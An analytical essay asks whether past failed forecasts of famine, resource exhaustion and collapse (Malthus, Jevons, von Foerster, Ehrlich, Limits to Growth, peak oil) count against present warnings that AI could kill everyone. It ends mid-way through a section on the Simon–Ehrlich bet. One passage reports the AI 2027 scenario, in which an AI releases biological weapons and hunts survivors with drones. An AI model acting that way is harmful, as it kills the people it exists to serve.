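# Failed predictions of famine and collapse as evidence against warnings of catastrophe

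## The argument from failed predictions of doom

For more than two centuries people have predicted that famine, exhausted resources or some other disaster would soon overwhelm humanity, and most of those disasters never came. According to the track-record argument, a new warning of catastrophe is probably false because past ones failed. Writers have used this argument against fears of nuclear war, oil shortage and climate change, and in the 2020s many of them also used it against the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone.

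Many of the failed predictions are Malthusian forecasts, that is, predictions that population or consumption will outrun food or resources and bring famine, exhaustion or collapse. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, became the best-known modern forecaster of this kind with *The Population Bomb* (1968). The journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, credits Ehrlich with at least being specific in predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve within about a decade, which did not happen. Ehrlich's great opponent, the economist Julian Simon, held that human ingenuity finds ways around scarcity, and he won a famous bet against Ehrlich over the prices of metals.

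The comparison with AI took its current form in the spring of 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher, had just argued in *Time* magazine that a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Within the week, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old scares, replied with *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). The essay opens with the sentence "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", remarks that it could pass for Yudkowsky's, and then attributes it to Ehrlich. It goes on to make four separate claims as though each followed from the one before: the famines never happened; people "can innovate out of resource scarcity"; evolution has left humans prone to see doom where there is none; and an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of powerful systems for six months was "ethically ruinous".

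Ehrlich died in March 2026, and the comparison resurfaced with his obituaries. In September, Jacob Coxon warned publicly that AI might end the human species within years. He had worked for about three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Issues & Insights printed his warning next to a famine forecast that Ehrlich made in 1970, in *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). Its editors wrote that they would be concerned if they had not heard countless such predictions before. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) traced a line of descent from *The Population Bomb*, through the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, to present AI forecasts. According to Recht, in each of them somebody extends an exponential curve until it reaches disaster.

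### The argument step by step

Few of these writers set out their reasoning in full. Written out, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Past warnings of catastrophe nearly all failed.
2. The warnings that people count when they say this are a fair sample of the warnings that people made.
3. The fact that we survived did not filter the record.
4. The new warning resembles the old ones in whatever made them fail.
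5. So the new warning is probably false.
6. So costly precaution against it is unwarranted.

Most of the public dispute is about premise 1, which is where the dates and embarrassing quotations come in. The premise is disputed even in Ehrlich's case, since he maintained to the end that his mistake was one of timing. But someone can grant premise 1 entirely without accepting step 5. Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* does so in its subtitle, which tells readers to keep listening to warnings about environmental catastrophe. The gap in the argument is usually at premise 4. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) argues that Ehrlich's past errors don't make him wrong now, but that they are a reason for doubt, because his new claim may rest on the same false premises as the old one. One has to check whether it does.

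Step 6 does not follow from step 5. A homeowner who thinks a fire this year very unlikely still buys insurance, because the loss would be ruinous and the premium is small. A warning may also be right while the proposed precaution is useless or worse than the danger. Getting from 5 to 6 requires a premise about the harm precautions do, and the better versions of the argument supply one. Pessimists Archive says that holding AI back will kill people whom AI-discovered drugs could have saved. James Lewis, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that norms based on exaggerated fear will stifle economies and hurt the poor most. There is a precedent for such harm. Ehrlich had urged coercive population control on India, and Demsas reports that the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards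 conditional on the operation. This is a serious argument for 6, but it concerns the harm done by acting on a warning, and it would need an answer even if the warning were sound.

### Reference classes, base rates, false alarms and misses

A couple who want to know when their new kitchen will be ready can ask the builder, or they can find out how long the last ten kitchens on their street took. Those ten kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. If eight of the ten ran late, the base rate of lateness, meaning the share of cases in the class that ran late, is 80 per cent. The couple will do better to start from that figure than from the builder's assurances. They may get a different figure if they count only kitchens by their own builder, and they can't determine which set to use by arithmetic alone.

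The track-record argument also depends on which predictions are grouped together. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Ronald Bailey (2023) groups the AI warning with forecasts of nuclear war, famine, mass extinction of animals and the end of cheap oil. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) uses mostly failed forecasts of great-power war and none of famine. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) uses a still broader class in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, calling our record of predicting disruptive historical and technological events, good or bad, "abysmal". With a class that broad, the argument also starts to count against predictions that nothing terrible will happen. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, for example, Alexander (2026) goes through a prominent sceptic's failed forecasts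 about AI progress.

The other two terms describe ways a warning system can fail. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted on the warning, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A miss is a harm that came although nobody warned of it, or after people were told it would not come. A house fire is a miss if the smoke detector has a dead battery and does not go off.

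The definition of a false alarm includes "even if nobody had acted" because some warnings fail only because people acted on them. These are self-defeating warnings. If a smoke detector goes off over a pan of burning oil and someone smothers the flames, the house survives, just as it does after burnt toast, but the alarm was a good one. Premise 1 counts warnings that did not come true, whereas the argument depends on false alarms, and a list of dated predictions doesn't distinguish the two. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) counts pollution among the dooms that never arrived and says that the normal operation of industry was perfectly able to deal with it. A few lines later, the same essay reports that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory during the 1970s. If the warnings helped to bring in those laws, they were not false alarms.

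A list of failed warnings also cannot include misses, the catastrophes that came without warning. Judged only on false alarms, a detector that never sounds would have a perfect record.

### Inductive, explanatory and debunking versions

People who make the track-record argument are often making one of three distinct arguments, and different evidence would refute each of them.

The inductive version of the argument is that few forecasts of doom have come true, so this one probably won't. Bailey gives four examples. Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against the human race surviving the century. Ehrlich predicted the famines. S. Dillon Ripley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, expected three quarters of all living animal species to be gone by 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell expected oil production to peak around 2022, with war and starvation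 to follow. Bailey concludes that AI fears call for "a grain of salt". He doesn't explain why the four forecasts failed, and he doesn't need to, because the argument relies only on how often such forecasts have come true.

A better count could refute this version of the argument. Suppose someone listed every serious warning of the past century, including those about harms that did arrive, and found that one in five came true. "Nearly all failed" would then be wrong, and a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would be worrying. The count would also need to distinguish real dangers that did not materialise from mistaken forecasts. Lewis describes AI in a CSIS essay as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, but also writes that nuclear war posed a real existential threat. If so, people who warned of nuclear war in 1963 were pointing at a real danger, and it is odd to count them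 with someone who misjudged the wheat harvest. Probabilistic forecasts are even harder to score. Mueller fairly complains that anyone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade can say, if we are still here, that they were "90 percent right". But if survival cannot show a forecast to be wrong, the forecast cannot be counted as a failure.

In the explanatory version of the argument, the forecasts failed for a common reason, which is that people solve problems. Daily Friend's *Rot in perdition, Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026) presents Simon's idea as the claim that human ingenuity is the ultimate resource. When something runs short, its price rises, which gives people an incentive to find more of it, use less, or switch to a substitute. A forecaster who projects today's consumption forward unchanged leaves out these responses. Easterbrook, in *All Predictions Wrong*,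 calls this error the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend" and finds it in predictions of oil exhaustion as much as in Ehrlich's work.

The explanatory version is the strongest of the three, to the extent that it is true, because it helps identify which new warnings to discount. A warning repeats the old mistake if it assumes that people won't respond as a shortage grows. But this version gives no reason to discount a danger that moves faster than people can respond, or one that problem-solving itself creates, and those who fear advanced AI say that it is both. The Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* calls innovation the "X factor" that Ehrlich underestimated, but concedes that one can't rely on it.

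It would also fail if the common cause were something else. Mueller thinks the great-power peace held because the international system was stable all along, but he also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is part of what saved us, the record of failed warnings is a poor reason to abandon it. An optimist could accept that restraint helped and still keep step 5, but could no longer get to step 6 so easily.

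The debunking version of the argument holds that people believe in doom whatever the facts are, so widespread belief in a particular doom is weak evidence for it. Pessimists Archive attributes this tendency to millions of years of evolution, while Lewis attributes it to a taste for frightening stories and an internet that rewards the people who tell them. Landau-Taylor gives the fullest treatment in Palladium, where he writes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply, and describes the life cycle of a predicted apocalypse. Intellectuals work out how some technology could in principle destroy civilisation. Popularisers then drop the caveats and predict the end within a decade or two. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, although nobody has refuted the prediction.

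These accounts don't fit together very well. Landau-Taylor finds no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution, and hardly any in the 1860s, when British intellectuals worried that the coal would run out. The fear took hold abruptly after the First World War. If it came from a disposition millions of years old, it ought to have appeared sooner. Landau-Taylor does consider the Christian movements that awaited the Last Judgment, but treats them as something different.

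Showing that fear of catastrophe follows the evidence, rising and falling with the danger, would refute the debunking version. The timing after 1918 seems to fit that pattern fairly well, since people grew afraid of industrial war just after they had seen one. Landau-Taylor answers that the war killed about the same share of people as the Seven Years' War or the Napoleonic Wars, and that what had changed was the public's faith in progress. That may be so, but people also reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive, and Landau-Taylor agrees that they were right.

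Even if the debunking holds up, it doesn't establish step 5 by itself. A nervous passenger who hears engine trouble on every flight gives the other passengers no information about the engine either way. The debunker may set the alarm aside and examine the case behind it. Landau-Taylor likewise says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be judged apart from the general pattern.

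### Mass death and extinction

All three versions tend to lump together catastrophes of very different size. Ehrlich's famines, had they come exactly as forecast, would have killed hundreds of millions out of some three and a half billion people, leaving most of humanity alive. Russell was talking about the end of the species. Palladium is mostly about the collapse of civilisation, which lies between the two, and mass death can fall far short of it. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Thirty Years' War and the Second World War each killed around 7 per cent of Europe's population, and closer to 40 per cent in the worst-hit regions, yet European civilisation carried on after both.

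Extinction takes more than a larger disaster of the same kind, because somebody or something has to reach the last survivors. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes an example from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In its darker ending, an AI releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours. Because people in bunkers and sailors in submarines survive, *AI 2027* adds a step in which drones hunt them down.

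The distinction between mass death and extinction helps the optimist in one way. Extinction is harder to bring about, since anything that kills everyone must first kill a great many people, so the repeated failure of forecasts of mass death is some reason to be more doubtful of forecasts of extinction. But the distinction also makes the argument depend more on premise 3, which hardly matters for famines. If a famine kills a tenth of a country, the survivors can record it and credit the forecaster who predicted it. Nobody would be left to record that a warning of human extinction had come true, so any list of such warnings compiled by a living person will show a base rate of zero, whether the danger was slight or we were lucky.

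## What the forecasters said and what happened

Checking premise 1, that past warnings nearly all failed, requires recording what each forecaster claimed would happen, by what date, and on what condition. People who quote old forecasts often leave out the condition.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated trend or policy continues. A doctor makes one by telling a heavy drinker "you'll be dead in five years unless you stop". If the patient stops and is alive after five years, the doctor was not wrong, as he would have been had he left out the "unless". The patient's survival doesn't prove the doctor right either, since nobody finds out what the drinking would have done. A forecaster can abuse the form by attaching a frightening result to a condition that was never likely to hold.

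### Malthus on population and food

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while food production can at best rise by the same fixed amount in that time. Population then grows as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and food as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Malthus calculated that after 225 years the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10. He took Britain's population to be seven million and calculated that after a century of unchecked growth it would be 112 million, with food for 35 million.

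Malthus argued that something must keep population down to the level of the food supply, so he did not expect Britain ever to hold 112 million people. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* lists his two kinds of check. "Positive" checks, such as disease, famine and war, raise the number of deaths, and "preventive" checks, meaning restrictions on marriage, lower the number of births. Malthus thought that these had always operated and always would, so he set no date. He did predict that most people could never escape poverty for long, because the population would grow whenever there was more food.

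That prediction failed. By the end of the 225 years, in 2023, world population had grown about eightfold and the food supply had grown even more. Great Britain had about 37 million people in 1901, and they lived better than their great-grandparents, although they imported much of their grain.

Historians still argue over how well Malthus described the world before 1798. Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, argues in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that Malthus's logic is valid but his premises are all at least slightly wrong. Malthus wrote just as British death rates began to fall while birth rates stayed high, and he took this rapid growth to be normal. Farming populations usually grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better farming method arrived before they reached any limit on their size. Devereaux adds that two societies with the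 same grain per head can live very differently if one also has clean water, pottery and tiled roofs. He accepts that population growth sometimes pushed wages down, most visibly in Europe before the Black Death, and that wages often rose afterwards.

The economic historian Gregory Clark takes nearly the opposite view in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), claiming that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. In 2011, Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared countries as they were in 1500 and found some support for Malthus. Places with better land and an earlier start in farming had denser populations but hardly higher incomes, as his theory implies.

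Neither side thinks Malthus's account fits the world after 1800. If Clark is right about the earlier period, the account did fit thousands of years of experience, and the pattern broke within a few decades of Malthus describing it. The case is therefore awkward for anyone who reasons from long records, including optimists.

### Jevons on coal

William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, asked in *The Coal Question* (1865) how long Britain could keep growing on cheap coal. Consumption had been rising by about 3.5 per cent a year, and Jevons projected that rate forward from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million tons in 1961. Britain would then use roughly 100 billion tons over the period, but the best geological estimate was that miners could reach only 83 billion. Jevons concluded that the growth could not last. He expected coal to become more expensive as miners dug deeper, and Britain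 to lose its lead to countries with cheaper fuel, but he did not expect the mines to run out.

British coal output peaked in 1913 at a little under 300 million tons, and in 1961 it was about 190 million. So Jevons was right that growth of 3.5 per cent a year could not continue and that Britain would lose its lead. But he was wrong to think that national prosperity depended on coal. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, with plenty of coal still in the ground. Calling his forecast a failed prophecy of doom would be harsh, but its pessimism was misplaced.

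### The formula that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In hyperbolic growth, the yearly percentage increase rises as the population grows, instead of staying the same as it does in exponential growth. In their model this happens because people can communicate and cooperate, and are better at staying alive when more of them cooperate.

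With *t* for the year and *N* for the population in billions, their formula was:

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that population roughly doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. The doublings come faster and faster until the formula gives an infinite population at a definite date. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

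For 1960, with 66.87 years left, raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion people. The real figure was about 3.0 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, the same calculation gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
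| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Commentators disagree about when the formula stopped matching the real population. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says it tracked population closely until the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. Most of the disagreement arises because, as the table shows, real population was above the prediction for more than thirty years before the prediction rose sharply above it.

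The totals were a poor test of the model because they continued to look accurate for decades after its main assumption began to fail. The model assumed that larger populations grow faster, but according to TechSpot that link weakened in the mid-1960s, within a few years of publication. The formula implied annual growth of 1.5 per cent in 1960 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth was about 2 per cent in the late 1960s and about 1 per cent in 2020. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers still includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

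Von Foerster's prediction was conditional. According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two thousand years. TIME then reported that he did not really believe in the infinity. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The paper also had a practical purpose, since von Foerster and his two coauthors wanted people to bring the average family down to a little above two children, about the current world average.

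Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists on food, arguing that technology had always kept people fed and would do so for at least three more generations. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes this break with Malthus, which is easy to miss when the paper is listed among failed famine forecasts. The forecast was conditional and was never tested, because its condition stopped holding almost at once, which also made it useless as a guide to the future.

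### The famines of the 1970s

In *Famine—1975!* (1967), William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, forecast famine in poor countries by 1975 and argued that it was already too late for harvests there to catch up with births. They believed American surpluses could feed only some of the hungry, so they proposed sorting countries the way army surgeons sort the wounded, and they put India and Egypt among those that could not be saved. No great famine struck either country in 1975 or afterwards, and India's population has grown from about 500 million in 1967 to more than 1.4 billion.

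Ehrlich's book followed a year later. It opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", as Kovarik (2026) quotes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*. In the first edition, Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s in spite of any crash programme. Later printings changed this to the 1970s and 1980s, the version Dahl (2005) repeats in *Population Equation*. Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* (2026) quotes him going further in 1970, saying that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next ten years. That comes to between one and two billion deaths, when the world had about 3.7 billion people.

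People also often misquote Ehrlich. For example, sources differ on his remark that England would not exist in the year 2000. Kovarik attributes it to the 1968 book. Genetic Literacy Project dates it to 1970 and gives a weaker wording, in which Ehrlich would "take even money" on it. Even money means a probability of one half, which is still far too high but is not a flat prediction. *Population decline* (2024) quotes a 1971 speech in which the United Kingdom survives as a group of poor islands with some 70 million hungry inhabitants. In 2000 the country had 59 million people, and its doctors were worried about obesity. The Washington Examiner also treats the claim that the oceans would be lifeless by 1979 as a prediction, but that date comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 piece that Ehrlich wrote as a history from an imagined future.

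Even without the misquotations, the main forecast was wrong, as the record of famine deaths shows. The ranges below are totals of historians' estimates for the largest famines. They are rough because the highest estimate for a single famine can be several times the lowest.

| Decade | Famine deaths (millions) | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 1–5 | India, German East Africa |
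| 1910s | 1–5 | Persia, Lebanon and Syria |
| 1920s | 10–20 | Soviet Union, China |
| 1930s | 6–15 | Soviet Union, China |
| 1940s | 10–20 | China, Bengal, Soviet Union, Java, Vietnam |
| 1950s and 1960s | 15–45 | China, 1959–61 |
| 1970s | 1–4 | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| 1980s | about 1 | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |
| 1990s | 0.5–4 | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | under 1, or several counting all excess deaths in the Congo war | Congo, Sudan |
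| 2010s | 0.3–1 | Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen |

Alex de Waal, who studies famine, estimates that great famines killed an average of more than 900,000 people a year in the century before 1980, and about 75,000 a year since. Ehrlich wrote within a decade of the deadliest famine on record, so his fear was understandable. But in the decade for which he forecast hundreds of millions of deaths, famine killed perhaps a hundredth of that number, fewer than in almost any earlier decade.

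The famines that came after 1968 did not have the cause that Ehrlich gave. The Nigerian government blockaded the breakaway region of Biafra between 1967 and 1970. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and seized the rice. War and drought caused Ethiopia's famine in 1983–85, while North Korea's followed the loss of Soviet support and the breakdown of state rationing. Bangladesh in 1974 looks most like a Malthusian case because it was poor, crowded and flooded, but the economist Amartya Sen found that it had more food per head that year than in the years around it. Labourers starved because floods left them without wages just as the price of rice soared. One can still argue that rapid population growth left such places with less to fall back on, but that is a much more modest claim than Ehrlich's. In the 2020s war has again caused famine in Sudan, Gaza and other places.

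The world's food supply rose from about 2,200 calories per person per day in the early 1960s to over 2,900 in the early 2020s, according to the United Nations' food agency. Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* reports that maize, rice and wheat cost less than half as much in 2024, after inflation, as when *The Population Bomb* came out. The Washington Examiner reports that hunger fell from 37 per cent of the world's people in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2024. That comparison is somewhat off, since 37 per cent matches an old UN estimate for developing countries only, but hunger did fall steeply.

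### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* often appears in the same lists, though it mostly does not belong there. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Dennis Meadows, wrote it in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. They used World3, a computer model that links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Their main conclusion was that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072, and the most probable result would be a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity.

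The team ran the model many times with different assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in policy, industrial output and food per head start to fall early in the twenty-first century, and population falls some decades later. That run shows no collapse before 2000, so the comfortable state of the world in 2000 is not evidence against it.

Most of the mockery is aimed at a table of mineral reserves in an early chapter. Dividing known reserves by yearly use gives the number of years they would last at a constant rate, which the authors called the static index. If use grows each year, reserves run out sooner. With static index *s* and yearly growth rate *r*, the time left is:

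y = ln(rs + 1) / r

For oil, *s* was 31 years and *r* was 0.039, which gives about 20 years. The table also has a column for five times the known reserves:

| Resource | Constant use (years) | Growing use (years) | Growing use, five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Lead | 26 | 21 | 64 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

Adding the middle column to 1972 gives the "predictions" that gold would be gone by 1981 and oil by 1992. Environmentalists quoted those dates to call for conservation, and sceptics later quoted them to ridicule the book. The figures show only how long the deposits known in 1972 would last if use kept growing and nobody found any more. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the book, rightly points out that it never presents them as predictions. But the authors did little to prevent the misreading, and they did predict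 that most important minerals would be extremely costly in a hundred years. The column that assumes five times the known reserves has gold running out in 2001 and oil in 2022, so even that guess was too pessimistic. World3 didn't use the table. It treats resources as a single stock, large enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

Several researchers have since checked the model against data. Graham Turner, at Australia's national science agency, reported in 2008 that thirty years of figures followed the standard run quite closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios. The closest fits were a run with twice the original resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters until it matched the historical record better.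 Their version still shows overshoot and collapse, but the peaks are somewhat higher and come a few years later than in the original. The downturn begins in the 2020s or soon after.

A good fit to past data is limited evidence for a forecast, since von Foerster's curve also fitted for more than thirty years. The World3 scenarios lie close together until about now, as Herrington acknowledges, so data from the years of growth can't show which of them the world is following, or whether it is following any. Nebel and colleagues chose parameters to match the past but kept the original equations, which produce the collapse. Critics had attacked those equations from the start. Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, told the US Congress in 1973 that the World3 team let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology could advance only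 in occasional steps. The model's results also depend heavily on the total stock of resources, which nobody can measure.

*The Limits to Growth* has therefore neither failed nor been vindicated yet. The recalibrated version will have failed if industrial output and food per head are still rising in the late 2030s.

### Peak oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that oil production in the United States would peak between 1965 and 1970, depending on how much oil there was to find. It peaked in 1970, which made him famous. He also predicted that world production would peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced more than twice that in 2000 and output was still rising.

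Colin Campbell, whose forecast of war and starvation Bailey quotes, wrote "The End of Cheap Oil" with Jean Laherrère in 1998. They expected output of conventional oil, the kind that flows readily from ordinary wells, to start falling before 2010. They were close on that narrow point, since the International Energy Agency judged in 2010 that conventional crude had peaked in 2006. Then American drillers learned to fracture shale. US production, which had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008, passed its 1970 record in 2018 and has since exceeded 13 million, so Hubbert's forecast held only for the kind of oil he knew about. World supply of all kinds of oil is now above 100 million barrels a day.

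Oil is finite and output will peak one day, so the prediction of an eventual peak hasn't been refuted. The alarm came from two further claims, that the peak was imminent and that the economy could not cope with it. The first was wrong, and the second has not yet been tested.

### Ehrlich's defence and the argument over his legacy

Ehrlich defended himself for more than fifty years. One defence was that critics had mistaken scenarios for predictions. *The Population Bomb* does contain three scenarios, which he labelled as possibilities. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the original book with him, conceded that the scenarios were badly off, especially in their timing. But the original book's forecast of mass starvation is unconditional and appears on the opening page, outside any scenario.

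Ehrlich also maintained that the hunger had come, but less visibly than he had expected. The Ehrlichs wrote in 1990 that at least 200 million people, mostly children, had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. In *Future collapse* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2013), they asked whether "Malthus (or we)" had really been wrong, given that roughly 850 million people were seriously undernourished, nearly as many as were alive in Malthus's day. This is his best defence, since children who die of measles because they are underfed don't appear in any table of famines. But his forecast was still wrong, because he had predicted that the death rate would rise, and it fell. The Ehrlichs also granted in 2013 that the food then produced could nourish everyone adequately if people shared it equally, whereas the warning in 1968 had been that there would not be enough.

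In 2009, with climate change and toxic pollution in mind, Ehrlich said that the book's most serious flaw was that it had been "much too optimistic". His view of environmental damage drew on a formula he developed with the physicist John Holdren, I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence (consumption per person) times a factor for technology. The geographer Danny Dorling objects in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (*Nature*, 2026) that consumption per person is total consumption divided by population, so population cancels out, leaving total consumption times technology. The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that population is irrelevant, because total consumption depends partly on how many people are consuming. Ehrlich may well have been right about environmental damage, but that would not make him right about famine, which was a separate prediction.

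Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), and the obituaries were divided. Stanford colleagues praised his courage and his work on how plants and butterflies evolve together. Kovarik called his warnings overstated but plausible at the time, noting that Norman Borlaug, who led the effort to breed better wheat, had himself said in 1970 that it offered only a temporary reprieve. Dorling wrote that the emphasis on population "has not proved to be justified" and that Ehrlich never expressed regret for the policies his work encouraged. In a 2023 post quoted by Genetic Literacy Project, Ehrlich said he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones". This was probably his last word on the matter.

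The dispute resumed on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute calling him a visionary. Demsas replied on 3 December. She complained that the tribute gave only one paragraph to the book that made him famous and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She noted that the journal had also honoured Stephen Hawking, whose 1971 prediction about merging black holes was later confirmed by physicists. She thought his admirers should address his predictions as well as his work on butterflies.

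In March, *The New York Times* had used a gentler word for the predictions, "premature", and the *Washington Examiner* objected. The objection is fair as far as famine goes. A forecast is premature if the world is moving towards it more slowly than expected, but food per person mostly rose for more than half a century after 1968.

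## The Simon–Ehrlich wager as a test of scarcity

Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon left less room for dispute than his famine forecasts, whose meaning he could argue over for fifty years. In 1980 the two men agreed on what to measure, when to measure it, and who would pay whom depending on the result. Simon won, and optimists have cited the result ever since as proof that the world is not running out of resources. The long record of metal prices supports them fairly well, but the bet itself is much weaker evidence because prices over a single decade depend heavily on luck.

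### The terms

Simon, the less famous of the two, started the dispute. The historian Paul Sabin, author of a book about the bet, told NPR that Simon had published an article in *Science* denouncing Ehrlich "and all people like him". According to the Independent Institute, Simon then asked in *Social Science Quarterly* how often a prophet has to be wrong before people stop believing in him. He offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich accepted, together with John Holdren and the ecologist John Harte, and *The Doomslayer* (Regis, 1997) quotes him as saying he did so "before other greedy people jump in".

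Simon let his opponents choose the materials and any period longer than a year. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal. If the real (inflation-adjusted) price of the basket was above $1,000 at the end, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was below, they would pay him. They adjusted for inflation using the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), which tracks the cost of what a typical urban household buys.

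Simon had by then cut the stake from $10,000 to $1,000, and Ehrlich's side complained. In a 2020 paper republished by HumanProgress, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy point out that the cut saved Ehrlich's side more than $5,000. They also describe a clause that voided the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Wars tend to raise metal prices, so the clause presumably protected Simon. It nearly applied, since American troops were already in Saudi Arabia that September, facing the Iraqi army in Kuwait, but the fighting did not start until January 1991.

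### The cheque for $576.07

In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Writers usually quote that sum alongside a real fall of 36 per cent, and the two figures seem to conflict, because $576 is almost 58 per cent of $1,000. They agree once one notices that the cheque was in 1990 dollars. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*, the index stands at 84.0 for September 1980 and 132.7 for September 1990. For the bet to end in a draw, the basket would have had to cost:

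$1,000 × 132.7 / 84.0 = $1,579.76

Ehrlich owed the shortfall, so the basket's actual cost in 1990 was:

$1,579.76 − $576.07 = $1,003.69

The basket's real price therefore fell by 36.5 per cent (576.07 / 1,579.76). Its nominal price had hardly changed, so Ehrlich's cheque was almost exactly equal to ten years' inflation on $1,000.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) and *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) both report that the cash prices of all five metals fell. That can't be right, because the basket would then have cost less than $1,000. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound, and tungsten also fell, but the cash prices of copper and nickel rose, though more slowly than prices in general. *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Hannah Ritchie, Our World in Data, 2025) finds that copper was around 20 per cent cheaper in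 real terms in 1990 than in 1980. With inflation of nearly 60 per cent, that means its cash price rose by about a quarter.

For chromium the answer depends on what one calls chromium. The US Geological Survey gives yearly import values for the ore, for ferrochromium (the alloy that steelmakers buy) and for the pure metal in *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2012):

| Product | 1980 ($ per tonne) | 1990 ($ per tonne) | Cash change | Real change |
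|---|---|---|---|---|
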